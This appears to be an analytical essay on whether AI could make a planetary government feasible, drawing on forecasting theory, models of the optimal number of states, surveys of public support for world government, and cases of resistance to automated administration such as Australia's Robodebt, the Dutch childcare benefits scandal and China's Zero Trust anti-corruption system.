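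In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas pointed out that patterns in past data reflect how people behaved under the old policy, and that they may behave differently under a new one. Suppose a town has 1,000 houses with ten windows each. A government that taxes windows at one shilling each might expect to collect 10,000 shillings. If each owner bricks up three windows to avoid the tax, it will collect only 7,000, even though its count of windows was correct before the tax.

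Lucas proposed modelling what people want and what they can do, since these are less likely to change with the policy. AI could improve such models, and a trial of the window tax in one town would have shown people bricking up their windows. Better methods can therefore partly overcome the problem Lucas identified. This is harder when people keep inventing new ways around a rule, as Chinese cities did by cleaning the air around pollution monitors.

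### Small errors and future discoveries

In some systems, small errors in measuring the present grow until the forecast is useless. In the 1960s, the meteorologist Edward Lorenz showed this in simple models of the weather. If a forecast's error doubles every week, an initial error of 0.1% will grow to about 100% in ten weeks. Measuring the present a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only ten weeks.

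Kuran's society of ten potential protesters was similarly sensitive, since a small change in one person's courage increased the number of protesters from one to nine. But some things about a society are still predictable, such as next year's population, which depends very little on anyone's courage. A government can also plan for a possible revolt without knowing its date.

The philosopher Karl Popper argued more generally, in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), that nobody can predict the future course of history, because it depends heavily on the growth of knowledge. Nobody can predict scientifically what people will know in future, because anyone who could state a discovery in advance would already have made it. For example, someone who in 1930 had described exactly how a nuclear reactor would work would have invented the reactor.

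The argument still allows some forecasts about future knowledge. A government may reasonably expect researchers to find a vaccine for a new disease, even though no one yet knows what it will contain. However, even a superhuman AI could not know the results of its research before doing it. If AI also speeds up discovery, it may make history less predictable while improving forecasts of everything else.

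Recent experience fits this possibility. According to Alexander, leading human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems that year. Within months, AI solved one of these famous mathematical problems, which carry million-dollar prizes.

### When a forecast changes what it predicts

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study forecasts that influence their own outcomes. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her more interest, which makes default more likely. If the bank keeps retraining its model on the results, it may reach a point where the forecasts no longer change. They call a model at this point performatively stable. Formally, a model with parameters θ\* is stable if

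θ\* = arg min over θ of E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(θ\*).

Here *D*(θ\*) is the distribution of outcomes when the bank acts on model θ\*, and ℓ measures a model's error. In words, no other model would fit those outcomes better than θ\*.

Suppose half of a bank's borrowers are good risks and half are bad risks. The bank forecasts that the good risks will repay with probability 0.5 + θ. Their actual probability of repaying is 0.7 + 0.2θ, which rises with θ because a higher forecast gets them a lower interest rate. For the bad risks, the forecast is 0.5 − θ and the actual probability is 0.3 − 0.2θ.

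- If the bank forecasts 70%, then θ is 0.2 and 74% repay, so the bank will raise its forecast.
- If the bank forecasts 75%, then θ is 0.25 and 75% repay, so the forecast is stable.

A stable forecast doesn't necessarily have the lowest error. If the bank exaggerated its forecast for the good risks to 83%, about 77% would repay. The forecast would be wrong on average, but its mean squared error would fall from about 0.188 to 0.183 because the borrowers would be easier to tell apart. The bad risks would also repay less often. A forecaster judged only on error can therefore gain by making people more predictable, even if that leaves some of them worse off.

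The review *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) distinguishes between learning patterns and steering people towards outcomes that are easier to predict. It also discusses "performative power", a measure of how far a digital platform can steer its users through its predictions. A planetary government could have a lot of this power because people would have no rival government to turn to.

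In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy are generally impossible because people react to them. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954 that a forecaster can sometimes allow for the reaction. Suppose a city forecasts the share of drivers who will use a bridge, some drivers avoid the bridge if they expect it to be busy, and a forecast of *p* leads to an actual share of 0.8 − 0.6*p*. If the city forecasts 80%, only 32% will use the bridge, but if it forecasts 50%, the forecast will be correct.

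A public forecast that remains correct after people react to it always exists if their reaction changes smoothly with the forecast, because at some point the forecast and the outcome must be equal. It may not exist if people react to a threshold. Suppose a relief agency sends food to any district where the official forecast puts the risk of famine above 50%, and the true risk is 10% with food and 70% without it. Any forecast above 50% brings food and reduces the risk to 10%, while any other forecast leaves the district without food and the risk at 70%, so no forecast is correct.

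In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proves that a forecaster can avoid this problem by choosing at random between forecasts. The relief agency's forecaster could announce exactly 50% two-thirds of the time and slightly more than 50% the rest of the time. Famine would then occur half the time, as announced. But the district would get no food two-thirds of the time, even though sending food every time would have kept the risk of famine at 10%.

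Perdomo concludes that forecasters should consider how their forecasts steer events as well as whether they match outcomes. This seems right, and in the famine example the best decision is obvious once someone has estimated the food's effect. But a government that uses forecasts to steer people has a reason to publish whichever forecast produces the behaviour it wants, and people who realise this may stop believing its forecasts. Keeping the forecasts secret would prevent reactions to their publication, but people would still react to what the government did.

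### Steering by fast feedback

A thermostat keeps a room warm without forecasting the weather. It measures the temperature, turns the heating on or off, and measures again. Similarly, a government can release grain when prices rise and stop when they fall, without knowing why they rose.

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby showed that a controller can reduce the variety of outcomes only as far as the variety of its responses allows. He called this the law of requisite variety. Suppose a ministry faces 1,000 kinds of local problem and has ten standard responses. If any given response has a different outcome for each kind of problem, there will be at least 1,000/10 = 100 different outcomes, however well the ministry chooses. To get the same outcome everywhere, it would need 1,000 responses.

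AI could help a ministry design and deliver many more responses than a human staff could. A ministry can also reduce the number of different responses it needs by choosing ones that work in many situations. Cash, for example, helps a hungry family whichever crop failed. But a central government for the planet would presumably face a wider range of problems than any one country does, and it would give up responses it needed if it insisted on uniform rules.

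Project Cybersyn in Chile was an early attempt to run an economy using fast feedback. Salvador Allende's government had nationalised much of Chile's industry, and in 1971 it invited the British cyberneticist Stafford Beer to help manage it. Factories were to report figures such as output and absences by telex to a computer in Santiago, where software would check them for unusual changes. A factory would have a set time to fix a problem before the system alerted the next level of management, so Beer did not expect the centre to direct every factory. His team also worked on a simulator for forecasting further ahead, but it remained experimental.

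Chile's Cybersyn telex network was most useful in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike. Officials used it to find out where goods were short and which roads were open, and directed the trucks that were still running. This kept some supplies moving, but it is better evidence for the value of fast communication than for automated control, since people read the messages and made the decisions. The strike ended after President Allende brought military officers into the cabinet. According to Eden Medina's history of the project, the system had reached only about a quarter of the nationalised firms by May 1973. A military coup overthrew Allende that September, and the project ended.

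Cybersyn never ran long enough to show whether it could have managed an economy. Current AI could read every factory's records continuously, which Beer's single computer could not. But Chile's government also faced high inflation and fierce political opposition, and faster production figures would not have resolved either.

### Delays and one-off events

Fast feedback is valuable because acting on old information can make a problem worse. Suppose a province is short of 100 tonnes of grain, and each month the government raises its supply by the latest known shortage or cuts it by the latest known surplus. If the figures are up to date, the shortage is gone in one month. If they are a month old, the province has a shortage of 100 tonnes for two months, a balanced supply for one, a surplus of 100 tonnes for two, and a balanced supply for one. In this simple model, the cycle then repeats indefinitely.

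The government could settle the system by correcting only a quarter of the previous month's shortage each month, which would make the sequence 100, 100, 75, 50, 31 and so on towards zero. Up-to-date figures would let it correct problems quickly and safely. AI could shorten the time it takes to collect figures and decide what to do, but it can do much less about how long a policy takes to work. A new way of teaching six-year-olds may not affect their wages for fifteen years, and the German foresters waited about a century to see the full effects of their planting.

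Governments also cannot use feedback to correct a mistake that is irreversible. A government can adjust grain deliveries every month, but to prevent a catastrophe such as nuclear war it has to rely on theory, near misses and caution. Even an excellent forecaster would have few past cases to check its probabilities against.

### Learning without other countries

Experiments are a better way to learn what a policy does, but governments can run few of them on whole countries. Suppose a reform raises annual growth by one percentage point, while growth varies between countries with a standard deviation of three points for other reasons. If ten countries adopt the reform and ten do not, the standard error of the difference between the two groups is about 1.3 points, which is larger than the effect. Reducing the standard error to half a point would require 72 countries with the reform and 72 without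 it, which together make up most of the world's countries. This calculation also assumes that someone could assign the reform at random.

Separate states make a poor experiment, but they allow some comparisons. After 1945 Germany became two states with a shared language and much shared history, but very different economic systems. By 1989 West Germany was much richer. The two halves had not started out identical, so their economic systems did not account for the whole gap, but the comparison provided evidence about those systems that East Germany's own statistics could not. If East Germany had governed the whole world, its economists could have compared each year only with earlier years, and they might have mistaken general technical progress for the success of its policies.

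A single world government could run trials in its own districts, and its power over billions of people could make them larger and better designed than any state has managed. It might learn faster than separate countries do about policies such as school meals or fertiliser subsidies. But the central government would have to approve each trial, and its own failure would affect every district taking part.

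The government could not use such trials to test policies that apply to the whole planet, such as a single currency or the rules for choosing its own leaders. It could change these policies over time, but other conditions would change too. It could also compare itself with the independent states of the past, though this would become less useful as technology and people's expectations changed. If a century of planetary government left everyone somewhat poorer than separate countries would have, no separate countries would remain for comparison.

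## Identity, consent and the number of states

The number of countries has grown as communication has become cheaper. Adjusted for inflation, a three-minute telephone call from New York to London cost about $53 in 1950 and about $3 in 1990. *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries* (Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg, 2004) counts 76 independent countries in 1946 and 193 in 2002. If poor information had been the main limit on the size of states, cheaper communication should have led to larger ones.

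### Why the number of states rose

The nineteenth century fits the information account better. *Globalization and Political Structure* (Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura, 2017) counts 125 countries in 1820 and 54 by about the First World War, a period when railways and the telegraph spread. The number then rose to more than 190 today, even as communications kept improving. Since 2002 only Montenegro and South Sudan have joined the United Nations, so the internet apparently hasn't merged or broken up many states.

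This is a rough test, because much else changed after 1945. Cheap communication may have held together some countries that would otherwise have split. If it did help large states, other forces outweighed that effect.

Decolonisation explains the largest part of the increase. More than 80 former colonies have become independent since 1945. Britain and France could contact their colonies far more quickly in 1960 than in 1900, so slow communication does not explain why they lost them. The Second World War had weakened both countries, and their colonial subjects had newspapers, radios and political parties of their own. Better communication helps rulers govern, but it also helps people organise against them.

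The economists Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore give three more reasons in E-International Relations' *What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?*. Democratic governments find it harder than dictators to ignore minorities who want to leave. A more peaceful world reduces the need for a large army. Open trade lets a small country sell to the whole world, so it no longer needs a large home market. Singapore, for example, has five or six million people and is one of the richest countries in the world.

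However, the trade explanation does not account for the century after 1820, when international trade also grew more than fourfold but the number of countries fell by more than half. Gancia and colleagues try to explain both periods with one model, which builds on an earlier one by Alesina and Spolaore.

### The efficient number of countries

*On the Number and Size of Nations* (Alesina and Spolaore, 1997) treats the number of countries as a trade-off. Large countries spread the cost of government over more taxpayers, but more of their people live under policies that do not suit them.

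In the model, the world is a line of length 1, with a population of 1 spread evenly along it. Each government costs *k*, however many people it serves. Its services are worth *g* to someone living at the capital. People lose a fraction *a* of that value for each unit of distance from the capital, so someone at distance *d* loses *gad*. Distance represents both physical distance and differences in what people want.

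If there are *N* equal countries with their capitals in the middle, each country has length 1/*N*. People live between 0 and 1/(2*N*) from their capital, so the average distance is 1/(4*N*). The total cost to the world is

*Nk* + *ga*/(4*N*).

The first term is the cost of the governments and the second is the cost of poorly fitting policies. An extra country adds *k* to the first and saves about *ga*/(4*N*²) on the second. The total is lowest when these are equal, which gives

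*N* = ½√(*ga*/*k*).

| Cost of distance (*ga*) | Cost of a government (*k*) | Efficient number of countries |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 10 |
| 400 | 0.25 | 20 |
| 100 | 1 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 10 |

Cheaper administration alone would raise the efficient number of countries, because smaller groups could then afford their own governments. AI would lower that number only if it reduced the cost of distance by a larger proportion than the cost of government. If it cut both by three-quarters, the efficient number would stay at ten.

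A single world government is far from efficient in this example. One country costs *k* + *ga*/4 and two cost 2*k* + *ga*/8, so one is better only if *ga* is less than 8*k*. Since *k* is 1 here, the cost of distance, *ga*, would have to fall by 98%, from 400 to 8.

How far AI could reduce *ga* depends on why distant government suits people badly. Part of the reason may be the government's ignorance, as when a ministry sends a village the wrong seed. The rest is disagreement, as when two regions want different divorce laws and the central government has to choose one. Suppose each accounts for half of the 400. If AI eliminated all the ignorance, *ga* would fall to 200 and the efficient number of countries would be seven. For that number to fall to one, AI would also have to help a single government satisfy people who want different things.

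### Who gains from a larger country

Even an efficient merger can leave some people worse off. David Friedman, reviewing Alesina and Spolaore's later book for the Independent Institute, points out that people on a country's periphery pay as much as everyone else. With ten countries, *ga* at 400 and *k* at 1, everyone pays a tax of 10, and someone on a border also loses 20 from distance, for a total of 30. Under a world government the tax would be 1, but people at the ends of the line would lose 200 from distance. People at the world capital would lose nothing from distance and save 9 in tax.

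The winners could in principle compensate the losers, but the people at the edges would have to trust the centre to keep paying after they had given up their independence. Alesina and colleagues find that if such promises are not credible and regions can vote to leave, there will be more countries than is efficient.

Dictators produce the opposite result. Alesina and colleagues consider rulers who draw borders to maximise their combined revenue but must keep a share δ of their people at some minimum level of welfare to avoid revolt. In the notation above, the number of countries is √(*ga*δ/(2*k*)). If rulers have to satisfy half their people, there are again ten countries. If they have to satisfy only 2%, there are two, and below 1% a single ruler for the whole world brings in the most revenue.

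This suggests a less benign way for AI to lead to planetary government. Surveillance and automated police could reduce δ without making anyone better informed about what people need. In the model, though, rulers cooperate, and a real dictator would probably not give up his country just because a merger would increase total revenue.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, the cost of government, *k*, is the same for a village as for the planet, so control loss and dishonest officials do not make large countries more expensive to govern. Alesina and colleagues argue that administrative costs limit a country's size only when it is very large. The median country has about six million people, so these costs can hardly explain why most countries are so small. A planetary government would be very large, but it would need only one more layer of officials than a country the size of India.

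The prediction about cheaper administration is also less certain than the formula suggests. *Citizen Preferences and the Architecture of Government* (Bourgeon and Breuillé, 2018) models governments that choose both the quality of their administration and the size of the area it covers. With a single level of government, cheaper administration leads to fewer jurisdictions, because each one spends more on quality and needs more taxpayers to fund it, but with several levels, it leads to more jurisdictions at each level and fewer levels. The model mainly describes jurisdictions within a country, but it shows that the direction of the effect depends on details that Alesina and Spolaore left out.

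Using one line to represent both geography and opinion also exaggerates the link between them. Alesina and colleagues call the assumption "extreme". A Londoner may agree about more with someone in Lagos than with someone in a village fifty kilometres away. If like-minded people are scattered around the world, splitting it into more countries does not give them governments that suit them better. The model also treats preferences as fixed, but governments have often used schools and military service to make their people more alike.

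Finally, a country in the original model has one government that does everything. Gancia and colleagues separate regulating markets from providing services such as schools and welfare. They assume that people in different places want different services but much the same market rules. Borders between different sets of rules restrict trade, and each additional level of government costs money.

When trade is modest, a second level of government is not worth its cost. As transport gets cheaper and trade becomes more valuable, countries first expand to remove borders, sometimes by conquest. Eventually they grow so large that their public services suit people badly. Small countries that provide services within an international union that handles trade then become the better arrangement. This is roughly what happened after 1945 with the European Union and the World Trade Organization.

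If government cost nothing, the best arrangement in this model would be a separate government for every locality and one world body to regulate markets. AI that made administration very cheap would therefore strengthen the case for a planetary authority with narrow powers over one that ran everything. The model's weakness is that it assumes people agree about market rules. Countries already disagree about data privacy, genetically modified food and the regulation of AI, so even a narrow authority would have to impose some decisions on people who opposed them.

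### How direct rule provokes nationalism

The sociologist Michael Hechter offers a reason why better communication might break up large states. Before the late eighteenth century, most large states ruled indirectly, partly because communication was too poor for anything else, so culturally distinct peoples largely governed themselves. Railways, the telegraph and cheap printing later let central governments send in their own officials and run schools and courts directly. In *Containing Nationalism*, Hechter argues that direct rule over a culturally mixed society is the main cause of the most common type of nationalism.

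Direct rule makes belonging to a minority matter much more to a person's prospects. A farmer under a local lord might never need to speak the language of the capital, but once the capital runs the schools, the courts and the railway, his son may need it to get a job in any of them. Direct rule also takes money and posts away from local leaders, which gives them a motive to organise people against the centre.

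Hechter (2000), in *Nationalism and Rationality*, reports some evidence for this. Hechter and a colleague compared newspaper-based data on ethnic conflict since 1970 with central governments' share of public revenue and spending. More centralised countries had more nationalist rebellion but less nationalist protest. Hechter suggests that decentralisation gives minorities the resources to demonstrate but makes them less eager for a state of their own. The result for rebellion holds after allowing for income per head, but the sample is small, with fewer than 30 countries for the 1980s. Governments may also centralise because they fear rebellion.

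Yugoslavia is an awkward case because it was highly decentralised and had little rebellion in the 1980s, but civil war broke out in the 1990s. Hechter blames outside shocks. The government had relied on foreign credit and on American support during the Cold War, and when these weakened, it had little left to offer the leaders of its republics. Hechter concludes that too little local autonomy encourages rebellion, while too much makes a country more likely to break up when its central government gets into trouble.

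If Hechter is right, AI could make planetary government easier to run but harder to accept. AI officials would cost little, so the centre would be tempted to decide things it had previously left to local leaders. It could still rule indirectly, but it would then have to keep enough money and authority to give those leaders a reason to stay.

### Kant's warning and Wendt's prediction

The philosopher Immanuel Kant gave the best-known warning against a world state in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). He argued that laws lose force as the territory they cover grows, and that a universal monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and finally collapse into anarchy. He thought differences of language and religion helped keep peoples from merging into such a state. He still considered a world republic right in principle, but expected states to reject it and proposed a league of free states instead.

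If AI let a distant government enforce its laws as well as a nearby one, Kant's claim that laws weaken with distance would no longer hold. But the despotism he warned of might then last, because in his account weak enforcement would eventually bring it down.

The political scientist Alexander Wendt reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Why a World State is Inevitable* (2003), he defines a world state as a global monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence, and guesses that one will emerge within 100 to 200 years. He argues that Kant rejected a world state partly because the technology of the time made one impossible. Since then, technology has made war far more destructive and has also allowed people to organise larger states.

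The driving force in Wendt's theory is the struggle for recognition, an idea from the philosopher Hegel. People and groups want others to acknowledge their independent standing and will fight for it. As weapons improve, these fights become too destructive, and states must find safer ways to settle their claims. Wendt expects them to move from a bare system of rival states to a society with shared rules, then to a world society, to collective security and finally to a world state. Each stage is unstable until everyone has secure recognition.

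The rise in the number of states does not refute this theory, since countries could multiply on the way to joining a common security system. But the desire for recognition could just as easily keep states apart. Many nationalist movements want recognition in the form of an independent state, and giving up that state might feel like losing that recognition. Fear of nuclear war may also lead states to avoid fighting each other without merging. The theory is difficult to test because it allows for long delays. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* describes Wendt as "somewhat of an outlier". According to that entry, practically nobody in the academic debate wants a centralised, coercive world government.

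### What people say about a world government

Consent matters in practice because people comply without being forced when they believe an authority has the right to rule, a belief known as legitimacy. The public is more favourable to world government than the academic debate might suggest, at least when the proposal sounds limited and democratic.

Ghassim and Pauli (2024), in *Who on Earth Wants a World Government, What Kind, and Why?*, surveyed about 42,000 people in 17 countries between 2018 and 2021. They randomly assigned each person one description of a world government. Some descriptions gave no details. Others specified that the government would represent people worldwide through elections or other forms of participation, that it would have the right and power to deal with global issues such as climate change but leave everything else to national governments, or both.

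| Description of the world government | Support, counting each country equally | Support, weighted by population |
|---|---|---|
| No details | 48% | 58% |
| Democratic | 67% | 71% |
| Limited to global issues | 66% | 69% |
| Democratic and limited to global issues | 69% | 72% |

Because Ghassim and Pauli assigned the descriptions at random, the differences between the rows are good evidence that democracy and limited powers make the idea more acceptable. The overall level of support is less certain. The survey offered no neutral answer, so people with no real opinion had to pick a side or skip the question.

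Farrar (2026), in *Who wants a world Parliament?*, discusses a survey of 117,000 people in 101 countries for the campaign group Democracy Without Borders. In it, 40% supported a citizen-elected world parliament to handle global issues, 27% opposed it and 33% were undecided. When the undecided third is excluded, support rises to 60%, which is not far from Ghassim and Pauli's results.

Farrar objects that people might answer differently about a parliament that could overrule their own government. Ghassim and Pauli's description partly meets this objection because it mentioned "the right and the power" to act. But they also assured people that their national governments would keep control of issues that are not global. Somebody would have to decide which issues were global, and migration, taxes and energy could all plausibly count.

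Another problem is that support was generally higher in poorer, weaker, less free and more populous countries. According to a letter about the survey in the South China Morning Post, 71% of respondents in mainland China supported a democratic world government limited to global issues, as did at least 75% in Egypt, India and several other countries. The United States was the only country without a majority in favor, at 45%. An authority that most of humanity supported might still fail to become a planetary government if the strongest countries stayed out.

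Surveys on particular global policies give similar results. Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch reported in *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (2025) that about three-quarters of people in four European countries, and just over half of Americans, supported a global carbon price that would fund equal cash transfers to everyone in the world. Respondents were told that the policy would cost people in their country money.

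Support in principle can disappear when people vote on an actual text. Surveys in 2004 found that most people in the European Union favoured a European constitution, but the following year 55% of French voters and 62% of Dutch voters rejected the one their governments had signed. Most people also seem to feel no urgent need for change. Ghassim's *Perceptions of a Global Democratic Deficit* found that most people in the same 17 countries did not regard the current system of global governance as highly undemocratic.

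### Whether people would accept decisions by AI

None of these surveys asked about a world government that relied on AI officials. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich tested a smaller version of the idea in 2020, asking 572 Germans to judge different ways of deciding the European Union's budget. Respondents tended to consider the process illegitimate when AI decided alone. When AI made suggestions and politicians took the final decision, respondents rated the process about as fair, and its results about as good, as when politicians worked without AI. In Indonesia, too, people preferred their neighbours' judgement to a slightly more accurate formula. The German experiment predates today's AI, and people who now use AI every day might answer differently.

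People might not accept a government just because it makes better decisions. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) draws on the philosopher David Estlund's point that knowing more than other people does not give anyone the right to rule them. For example, a doctor may know what a patient should eat, but that does not entitle her to order him to eat it.

Rost considers what would happen if an AI far more capable than people had governing authority. In some theories, people must be able to follow the reasons for the laws they live under, and they might be unable to follow this AI's reasoning. In others, people are free only if they can effectively challenge whoever has power over them, even if whoever holds that power is kind. Rost thinks that better institutions could help limit the AI's powers and make the system more robust, but that these two problems need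 new political theory.

The philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority offers a possible answer to Rost's argument. Raz held that an authority is legitimate if following its directions helps people do what they already have reason to do. People can judge this from the authority's record without understanding how it reaches decisions, much as passengers judge an airline. But they need to be able to assess the record themselves, which would be harder under a planetary government because there would be no rival to compare it with and it might control the statistics. Rost's argument also applies much more strongly to an AI that sets policy than to one that applies a published tax rule, because people can check the latter's decisions against the rule.

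In administration, though, setting policy is hard to separate from applying rules. Deciding one benefit claim may only mean applying a rule, but an AI system that decides hundreds of millions of claims a day, including those its rules do not clearly cover, is also making policy. In *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue that a human must remain answerable for some decisions however capable AI becomes. They call ability without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency".

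### Could AI build consent?

A defender of planetary government could reply that AI would help create the consent such a government needs. AI could offer every village schooling in its own language, translate debates in a world parliament instantly, and ask billions of people for their views. In Alesina and Spolaore's model, this would reduce *a*, the share of government's value that people lose with distance.

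Some evidence supports the part about consultation. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues had small groups of people in Britain discuss divisive political questions. A language model read their opinions and drafted a statement for the group to agree on. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and the groups were less divided afterwards. These results are encouraging, but the participants already shared a country, and the statements weren't binding.

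Translation would remove a real obstacle to political union, but people who share a language have often split into separate states. Gran Colombia, which united much of northern South America after independence from Spain, broke up around 1830 even though its elites all spoke Spanish. The Americas still have 18 Spanish-speaking countries.

Tailored services would help most where one person's choice does not restrict another's, as when neighbouring villages teach in different languages. But those villages share a climate, and a planetary government would presumably exist mainly to make decisions that apply to everyone, such as how much carbon the world may emit, how to share out that amount and when to use force. AI could explain these decisions to each person in her own language, but she could still be bound by ones she opposed.

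Small states could use the same technology. If AI lets a world government provide good services in Welsh cheaply, it would let an independent Wales do so too. Some people will also want their own nation to govern them even if a distant government would provide identical services.

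## Resistance to administration by citizens, officials and states

People can make it difficult for a government to rule without their consent, even if they don't openly rebel. Citizens can evade its rules or challenge them in court, officials can switch off the tools used to monitor them, and states can refuse to hand over what a planetary government would need.

### Evasion and false reports

James C. Scott studied everyday resistance in a Malaysian rice-growing village in the late 1970s. In *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he described how poor villagers resisted richer farmers and the state through foot-dragging, petty theft, pretended ignorance and false compliance. These methods need no leader or organisation, so the police have no obvious person to arrest.

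The villagers who farmed rice, for example, owed the state a tenth of their crop as an Islamic tithe. They registered less land than they farmed, handed over less rice than they had declared, and sometimes delivered damp grain or grain mixed with stones. By Scott's account, the state got less than a fifth of what it was due, though hardly anyone openly refused to hand it over.

AI would make much of this evasion harder. Satellite images could reveal the undeclared fields, and a cheap sensor could detect the damp grain. But catching many small cheats is easier than making them pay. Suppose a billion households each hide $20 of tax a year, and software can check each household for $1. The government could spend $1 billion to find $20 billion. But if 2% of households dispute the result, and each dispute costs $1,000 to settle, the disputes will cost $20 billion, and the government will lose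 at least $1 billion overall. AI could settle disputes more cheaply, but many people would then be appealing to the same kind of system that had accused them.

Small-scale resistance also often fails. In 2023, opponents of London's charge on older, more polluting vehicles damaged or stole hundreds of the cameras that enforced it. The city kept the charge, and most drivers complied.

### How Australians stopped Robodebt

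In a country with independent courts, citizens can also resist openly. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which assumed that people earned their annual income evenly over the year, ran from 2015 to 2019. *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (Beach, 2026), a Federal Court judgment in a class action, finds that the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, sometimes by taking money from tax refunds and bank accounts. Some victims went without food and some died by suicide, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

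People who challenged their debts often won, and a tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt, but the government kept using it. The department responsible paused the scheme in January 2017 after heavy public criticism. The scheme resumed after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, concluded that April that it was lawful.

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's investigation of the Robodebt scheme, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal for a Cabinet committee. The commission made both findings on the balance of probabilities and did not think there was enough admissible evidence to prosecute either official. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) quotes Catherine Holmes, who led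 a public inquiry into the scheme, expressing dismay that the Ombudsman, the tribunal and two other watchdogs had not presented "any hindrance" to it.

The scheme ended after Deanna Amato, a former student, challenged her debt in the Federal Court. In September 2019 the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of averaging were unlawful. The government conceded her case in November, and at about the same time stopped raising debts from averaging alone. BTW Media points out that no court had ruled on the whole scheme after a contested trial, but the threat of such a ruling seems to have been enough to make the government end it.

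Voters did less than the courts to stop Robodebt, re-electing the government in May 2019 while the scheme was still running. They had more effect in 2022, when they elected the opposition, which had promised a public inquiry and then set one up. New evidence from the inquiry led the court to set aside a 2021 settlement worth A$112 million and approve another A$475 million in compensation. SBS News reports that this money will go to about 125,000 people.

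SBS News puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. This appears to include all the debts the government cancelled, most of which it had never collected. Excluding cancelled debts and refunds, the cost of the two settlements was about A$660 million, including legal and administrative costs. That is still close to the A$751 million the government had collected through the scheme and had to refund.

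### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents received childcare benefits in advance, and the tax authority checked their claims later. If a parent had not paid her own small share of the childcare bill, or could not produce a document, the authority could demand the whole year's benefit back. Some families owed tens of thousands of euros. The authority used a risk model to help decide which claims to check most closely, and the model counted the lack of Dutch nationality as one sign of possible fraud. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

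In this case the courts were part of the problem, because the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years, until October 2019. Lawyers, journalists and a few members of parliament kept pressing the issue, and a parliamentary inquiry condemned the authority's conduct in December 2020. The government resigned in January 2021. In March, voters again made Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party the largest in parliament.

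Repairing the damage has been slow and expensive. NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports that the budget is approaching €12 billion, or nearly €300,000 per recognised parent, although some of this pays for administration and help for other family members. The foundation that handles most claims for additional damages was completing about 300 a month in September 2026 but needed to complete at least 675 a month to meet the government's target, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The cost may rise further because of a November ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, which van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) cite in their parliamentary questions, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*.

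### Who would stop a planetary Robodebt

The Robodebt scheme affected about 1.7% of Australia's population, a share that would be nearly 140 million people worldwide. A planetary government's size would not prevent it from having independent courts, a free press and elections, and one ruling from its highest court could stop such a scheme everywhere.

A planetary government might ignore the ruling. Australia's government ignored its tribunal for years but gave way in the Federal Court, partly because defying that court would have been politically disastrous. If a planetary government stopped caring about such consequences, there would be no foreign governments to impose sanctions or shelter the claimants, and no foreign newspapers beyond its reach. A federation could reduce this danger by letting its provinces keep their own courts, police and revenue. But the provinces would need enough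 power to defy the centre, which they could also use to block lawful and sensible policies.

Lawsuits and protests also give governments information. The people who disputed their debts were telling the government that its formula was wrong, and the government would have saved money by listening to them in 2016.

### China's Zero Trust system

Officials have more opportunities than citizens to disable a system that exposes them. The best-known example is a Chinese anti-corruption system that its researchers nicknamed Zero Trust. Chen (2019) reported in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* that the Chinese Academy of Sciences developed it with the Communist Party's disciplinary bodies. It searched more than 150 government databases for signs such as a sudden rise in an official's savings or a relative's bid for a public contract. It could also check satellite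 images to see whether a village had built the road it received money for.

The system had caught 8,721 officials since 2012, most of whom kept their jobs after a warning or minor punishment. It operated in only 30 counties and cities, mostly poor and remote, because the researchers wanted to avoid large-scale resistance from powerful officials. Some of these local governments then switched it off.

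This is only limited evidence that corrupt officials will not tolerate effective AI, though people often retell it as proof. Chen names only three places that abandoned the system, and one of them, Mayang county, is part of another, Huaihua city. The claim comes mainly from unnamed researchers, although a disciplinary official in Hunan province said his agency was one of the few still using the system and was "under enormous pressure". None of the local governments responded to questions.

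They may have had other reasons to stop. The system could not explain its conclusions well, and some officials doubted that it had any legal right to search sensitive databases. It is also unclear whether the system was unusually effective. It covered about 1% of China's administrative area, and the number of people it caught equaled 0.6% of the 1.4 million the party had disciplined nationwide since 2012. This comparison is rough because remote counties have fewer officials.

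China also kept using such tools despite local resistance. In early 2026 eight national agencies told local authorities to use AI to look for bid-rigging in public tenders, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*. Investigators in Zhejiang province had already caught an administrator who passed bribes from bidders to the committees judging their tenders, after AI flagged several of his projects. Officials in a remote county can probably block a trial more easily than a national policy. National leaders may be the greater obstacle, because they can exempt their own records from the AI searches they order.

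### States keep their data, chips and authority

A planetary government would need access to every country's data, a great deal of computing power, and authority to overrule national governments. States are trying to keep control of all three. China's Data Security Law of 2021, for example, forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official permission.

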